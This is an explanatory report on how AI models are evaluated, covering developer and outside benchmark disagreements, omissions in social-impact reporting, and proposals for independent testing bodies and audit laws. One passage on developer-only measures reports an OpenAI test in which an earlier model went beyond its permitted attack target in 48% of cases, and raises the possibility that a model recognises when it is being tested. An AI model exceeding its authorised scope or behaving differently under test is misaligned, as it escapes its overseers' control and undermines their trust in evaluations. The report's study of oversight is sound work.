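### When a developer's figures differ from an outsider's

A tester whose result differs from the developer's may have caught a false claim or may just have set up the test differently. The set-up can change a score a lot, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize, a non-profit, tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games with different set-ups.

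The scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model each position in a game and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, used for every company's models, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write down. In the other harness, the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories, using features OpenAI had designed for the model. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning effort the model used.

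| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize produced both headline scores, so neither is a false claim by OpenAI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher one.

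OpenAI had complained about the official harness before. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two extra settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra later supported its main point.

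Which figure is better depends on the question. A tester comparing models from different companies needs to use the same harness for all of them. A tester who wants to know what a model can do for a customer or a criminal needs settings close to those of the real product. A safety tester who used only the standard harness could badly underestimate a model's abilities. Testers therefore also depend on developers to tell them how to get the best out of a model. They may also have to use features they can't inspect. ARC Prize, for example, could not see the hidden reasoning that Astra carried from move to move.

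Two correct figures can make a misleading comparison if they come from different test setups. According to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was very large either way, but the reports exaggerated it. TNW admitted that it had made the same mistake.

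Developers' figures and outside figures can also agree closely. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the test, put the score at 97.6%, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in September 2026. Rounding would explain the difference. The agreement is only weak evidence that OpenAI's own testing is accurate, because OpenAI may have been quoting Epoch's result.

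None of these cases shows a developer inventing a number. An outsider could prove that one had only by running the same version of the model with the same settings and getting a clearly different score, and the developer controls access to that version and those settings. Choosing which true results to publish, as some developers could on Chatbot Arena, is harder to detect. Outside scores published after release help a little, but *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that the scores from Epoch and Artificial Analysis, another testing group, are not the ones people cite most often.

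### Subjects that developers leave out

Comparing scores works only where developers publish them. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked at what developers report about bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They compared 186 reports developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by third parties. They scored each from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result properly.

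Developers' reports scored an average of 0.77 for detail, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for the seven subjects being scored, so a paper on bias was almost certain to include a detailed evaluation of bias. But they checked developers' reports for all seven subjects, whether or not the developer had meant to cover them. The scores also don't measure how good the evaluations were.

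The researchers left out reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research because those deal with other dangers, such as biological weapons. Their results therefore don't show that developers neglect tests for dangerous abilities.

The researchers' choice of sources is a less likely explanation for the changes over time, because those changes come from comparing developers' reports with one another. The average detail score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The early figure covers only four models, but Reuel and colleagues found the same decline within individual companies. Reporting on bias also fell, though it recovered somewhat in the last quarter they studied.

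Interviews with ten people who work for developers suggest why some evaluations are never done or reported. One said companies don't want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything". Another said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten people can't represent the whole industry, but both remarks fit the theory that firms withhold bad news when doing so does them little harm.

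Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. Anyone who can use a model can test it for bias. To work out how much electricity its training used, though, they need data on the computing involved, and some computing providers won't even reveal where their data centres are. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and third parties had published almost nothing on the subject either.

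### Measures that only the developer can produce

Some of the most important safety figures also come from the companies themselves. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Outsiders could repeat this test if OpenAI gave them the tasks and the same versions of the models. They would want to know whether Astra had recognised the test and whether OpenAI had trained it on similar tasks.

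Outside testers can't calculate Anthropic's index of research automation because it describes work inside the company, which used its own models to make the ratings. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its Claude models had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure matters because AI systems that improve their successors could speed up progress so much that testers can't keep up.

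Anthropic could have reasons to report a number that is too high or too low. A high number makes its models look impressive to customers and investors, but it may alarm regulators. An outside team could check the index by rating a random sample of the same work, as METR did when it traced a random sample of messages. The team would need access to Anthropic's internal records and permission to publish a different number.

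## Proposals for independent AI testing bodies

Most outside testers of AI models work on terms set by a developer. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would change who pays the tester, who chooses it, or what it can demand to see. California has made one of these proposals law. Congress has moved more slowly. None of the AI bills that cleared the House Science Committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

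### A larger government tester

The simplest proposal is to give the US centre more staff, money and equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the centre, then called CAISI, into "CAISI+". Its own staff would test models for dangerous abilities and send warnings of severe threats directly to the president and the National Security Council. It would employ 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

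The plan includes a secure computing facility. Some tests need a model's weights, so the centre would have to keep a copy of the model, which a foreign government might try to steal. The federation cites an estimate that the facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. But the facility would have to withstand attacks by hostile states, and researchers at the consultancy Gladstone AI think that no existing data centre or AI laboratory could. A legal right to a model's weights would therefore be of limited use until the government had somewhere safe to store them, unless its testers worked on the developer's own servers.

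The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has estimated the cost of two versions of the centre. A limited version, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks. A better-equipped one, at $84 million, could do all the work set out for it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including work on international standards and on foreign AI projects.

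IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. The equipped centre's four main areas of work cost $52 million, enough for about 150 people at that rate. The computing budget is 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or almost $6 million. METR used free computing worth about $400,000 in one investigation at OpenAI, so the centre could afford around 14 investigations of that size a year.

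The staffing estimate may be too low. IFP assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major changes, and that their writers can move to other work. But OpenAI's Astra scored about 98% on FrontierMath's hardest problems, so that set can no longer show whether a later model is better. If tests for dangerous abilities become outdated as quickly, the centre will need its test writers permanently.

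IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget. That comparison exaggerates the need, because a test doesn't cost more in a country with a larger budget.

Congress is considering much smaller sums. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to IFP's limited version. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House Science Committee approved Republican Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June. The bill would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million. Transformer explains that some members wanted more, but a House rule stops a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Congress would also have to provide the money separately, because an authorisation only permits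 spending. The full $20 million would be a third more than the centre has now, but still less than IFP's minimum.

The Future of AI Innovation Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in February, would also write the centre into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

Neither the two spending plans nor Obernolte's bill would give the centre a right of access to AI models. The federation asks the White House only to study whether the centre needs such a right. Even with more money, the centre could therefore lose access to a new model, as Britain's well-funded testers did in September 2026. A public tester avoids the main problem of the Gujarat auditors, who had to please the factories that hired them. But none of the evidence from other industries shows how many more dangers a centre with $84 million would find than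 one with $15 million.

### Licensed private auditors

Private firms could do the testing instead, while the government decides which firms are competent and independent enough. Brundage and colleagues describe what such an audit would involve. The auditor gets as much confidential access as the audit requires to the model's internals, the company's training and governance records, and its staff. It chooses its own measures and checks the company's safety claims against what it finds. The company can correct factual errors but should have no undue influence on the conclusions. Its board and sometimes a regulator receive the full report, while the public may get a summary or an edited version.

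The proposal defines four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Level 1 is the best current practice. Level 2, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, requires more confidential information and a broader look at the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. If a law required audits now, the auditors would still have to trust the company on some points. METR had this problem at OpenAI, where both sets of records it compared came from the company.

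On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill that would make audits compulsory for companies that have trained the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), each company would have to publish a safety plan and hire a licensed auditor every six months to check that it was following the plan. The auditor would have full access to records, staff and systems. Before releasing a model, the company would also have to publish the risks it had assessed and the results. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the US centre would certify the auditors.

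Giving auditors full access by law would be a large improvement on METR's position. But the company writes its own safety plan, so even a weak plan could pass an honest audit. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. When companies in Gujarat did the same, certified auditors hid about two in three violations, so licensing alone is unlikely to keep AI auditors honest.

The penalties, up to $1 million a day for each violation, would affect smaller companies more. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a single violation could cost it most of its revenue for as long as the violation lasted. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day and would lose less than 2%. Companies would be free to ignore their auditors' recommendations, according to Transformer.

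The audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. That allows for six audits of each developer, which may be too little business to persuade a new firm to hire and train specialists.

Obernolte and Trahan have since split the draft into separate bills. The audit rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill with audits and transparency reports. They introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Democrats won the House in the midterm elections and will take over the committee in January, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). If the bill hasn't passed by then, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

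The draft's most contested provision would bar states for three years from making new laws on how companies build AI models. Liz Shuler, president of the labour federation AFL-CIO, told MeriTalk that restricting states in this way was "not acceptable" (*House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). States could still regulate how people use AI, but federal rules would replace the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. The critics have a point about speed, since California passed two laws on AI auditors while the federal version was still in committee.

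### What California's laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, as saying that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". Neither law requires anyone to have an audit, despite the article's headline. SB 813 states this expressly, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

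SB 813 creates a class of government-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. An applicant has to show its expertise, describe its methods and prove that the companies it assesses don't control it. California's Government Operations Agency must write the detailed criteria and the procedures for suspending an auditor that misleads it or has a conflict of interest. The bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an auditor charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

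That ban removes the most obvious incentive for an auditor to be lenient with a client, but the client can still hire a different auditor next time. The auditor must report to the state every year on its methods and funding, but it does not have to report its findings. SB 813 also does not provide for anyone to repeat an auditor's work.

The second law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits an AI company's internal controls for compliance with state law. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may do this work. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors must keep their reports for ten years and can't review their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company in the past 12 months. Members of the public can report misconduct, according to CalMatters,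 but people who have never seen the unreleased model or the company's records will rarely know that an audit was wrong.

SB 813 gives companies one reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that it was audited under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq finds the meaning unclear but thinks courts may count an audit in the company's favour. The wording refers to whether an audit took place, not to what it found, so a lenient audit might help a company in court as much as a strict one.

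Earlier versions of SB 813 included a state commission on AI safety and a duty to develop state safety standards. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) welcomed the 24 August amendments that removed these provisions, but still opposed both bills because it feared that California's rules would differ from national and international ones. OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

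On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to finish the criteria for approved auditors by 1 May 2027, eight months before the laws require, and to open the register during 2027. The state hasn't approved any auditors, so there is no evidence yet on whether voluntary audits under these laws work.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would choose auditors instead of letting developers choose their own. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an accredited firm when a developer needed an audit. The fees would also help new firms enter the market.

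Suppose five auditors are available, and four of them find 80% of a model's faults while the fifth finds 20%. A developer that wants a clean report hires the fifth. If the clearinghouse picks the auditor at random instead, the average share of faults found rises from 20% to 68%. The fifth auditor also no longer gains extra business by being lenient.

Of these proposals, this one most resembles the Gujarat reform, which also used assigned auditors and a central pool of money. But factories in Gujarat couldn't leave the scheme, whereas a developer that was assigned a strict auditor could stop paying the optional fee and hire its own auditor. The clearinghouse would probably need compulsory fees, like the FDA's for drug reviews, which would require an act of Congress.

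The Gujarat reform also relied on people who repeated the auditors' measurements. The federation wants the government to oversee auditing firms directly, but overseers who only read reports may miss the false ones, as Gujarat's Pollution Control Board did. To repeat some of the tests, overseers would need their own skilled testers and access to the same models. Gujarat also had more auditors than it needed, whereas the clearinghouse will have little choice of whom to assign if only two or three firms can test the most advanced models.

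Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose using private auditors partly because they believe recent Supreme Court decisions will make federal agencies less independent and less expert. Their clearinghouse would be under federal oversight, so it might face the same pressure.

### Research centres as a check on the NSA

Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA both set the secret threshold for dangerous cyber abilities and decide which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres work mainly for the government under long-term agreements that limit their other work. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

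A centre would examine the NSA's tests and assess models against them, and federal agencies would make the final decision. The centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, so they could start sooner than a new laboratory.

The centres take no money from developers, but their independence from the government is less certain. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint the centres and already pays them for other work. A centre that said the NSA's threshold was too high would be criticising part of its main customer. BRE was in a similar position with the British housing department, although it also needed manufacturers' fees. Requiring the centres to report disagreements to Congress's intelligence committees would let them bypass the agency they were checking.

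The findings would stay classified, so the public would learn little more than it does now.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. California may go further. Governor Newsom's order asked experts to advise by 16 November on placing state-approved auditors at developers' offices, Mondaq reports.

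An evaluator who works at the company all year could follow a model through training and see what changes after each test. That would largely solve the lack of time that both British testers and METR faced.

Working so closely with a company can also make an evaluator less independent, as it did with BRE's fire testers. The FAA's representatives at Boeing were Boeing employees, and Congress had to protect their right to speak to the FAA directly. An outside AI evaluator should be in a stronger position, but it would still need a similar right to report a danger without the company's permission. Company promises alone can't guarantee that right, because the company can withdraw them.

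The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could be useful, but no law guarantees what the auditor will see or what happens if it finds a serious problem.

### A bill that could delay a release

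Most of these designs let a tester find a problem but not block the model's release. The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the government that power. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before their first release and after major changes. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

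If the government missed its 60-day deadline, the developer could go ahead. Whether a model's review was completed in time would therefore depend on how many models the NSA could handle at once. If its team needed a month for each model and received three on the same day, it would finish two by the deadline, and the third could go on sale without a completed review.

The table compares the proposals. Where a proposal has no legal force, it shows what would happen under the proposed terms.

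| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Guaranteed access | Duty to publish | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger US centre (CAISI+, IFP, AI Security and Innovation Act) | Taxpayers | Government | No | None stated | No |
| Frontier AI auditing (Brundage and colleagues) | Usually the developer; alternatives wanted | Developer, with rules against shopping for a lenient auditor | Yes, according to the audit's scope | Public summary possible | Not among its main principles |
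| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Developer | Developer, from certified auditors | Yes | Developer publishes its own risk results | No |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer | Developer | No | Approved auditors report on methods, not findings | No |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Clearinghouse | Not among its four recommendations | Not among its four recommendations | Not among its four recommendations |
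| Federally funded research centres | Taxpayers | Defense Department | No, because the order is voluntary | No, the results are classified | No |
| Embedded evaluators and the White House accord | Not set by law | Not set by law | Only while the company agrees | None in law | None in law |
| American AI Security Act | Taxpayers | The bill names the NSA | Yes | None reported | Yes, within time limits |

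None of the proposals combines guaranteed access, a tester the developer doesn't choose and a duty to publish the tester's findings, but the designs could work together. For example, the US centre could back-check auditors assigned by a clearinghouse, and a law like the draft act could give the centre and the auditors access.

### Pay, politics, capture and delay

Governments can't pay AI researchers what developers pay them. IFP budgets for a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and says senior researchers will need special pay arrangements. The Senate's bill would make it easier to hire AI specialists. Governments can still attract skilled people despite the lower pay. Britain's institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, and many people in Washington rate the US centre's small team highly.

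IFP also supports a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships and joint projects at NIST, although taxpayers would still fund the centre's core work. This could bring in talented people, but developers shouldn't pay the salaries of anyone who tests their models. The foundation could accept their money for general training but not for testing.

What happened to the US centre in 2026 gives reason to fear political interference. The White House removed one director after four days and later stopped the centre from publishing. Transformer argues that writing the centre into law would help protect it from a hostile administration. This would make the centre harder to abolish, but a director could still face pressure to keep quiet. A legal duty to publish at least a summary of each test, except for details that would help an attacker, would address that pressure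 more directly. The Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, and the National Academies would also review the work of CAISI+ after three years.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. That would remove one conflict of interest but wouldn't protect the centre from the White House, which can give orders to either department.

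Private auditors have weaker ties to politicians than government testers do, but closer ties to developers. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and creating an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees accountants of listed American companies. These proposals are sensible, but the Gujarat trial suggests that assigning auditors, fixing their fees and repeating some of their tests would help more.

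A government that wants to supervise private auditors will still need its own testers. The draft Great American AI Act would partly provide for this by authorising $100 million a year for the US centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If Congress passed the audit rules without the money, the centre would have to license auditors and judge their work with its present staff, leaving it in a similar position to the FAA's small Boeing office.

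Testing can also delay a useful product. If a model would earn $1 billion a year, a 30-day wait postpones or loses about $82 million in sales, almost as much as IFP's yearly budget for an equipped centre. Users wait too, and some may need the new model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

Testers can avoid much of the delay by starting early. European laboratories test vaccine batches while the manufacturer is still testing them, and an embedded evaluator could likewise test a model while it is being trained. The audits in the draft act take place every six months regardless of release dates, so they needn't delay any release. But developers often change a model until shortly before launch, and results for an earlier version may no longer apply. Boeing's safety analysis had a similar problem because it described an early version of MCAS. Some testing therefore has to wait for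 the final model. How long it is worth waiting depends on how dangerous the model might be, which the evidence from cars, drugs and drinking water can't establish.
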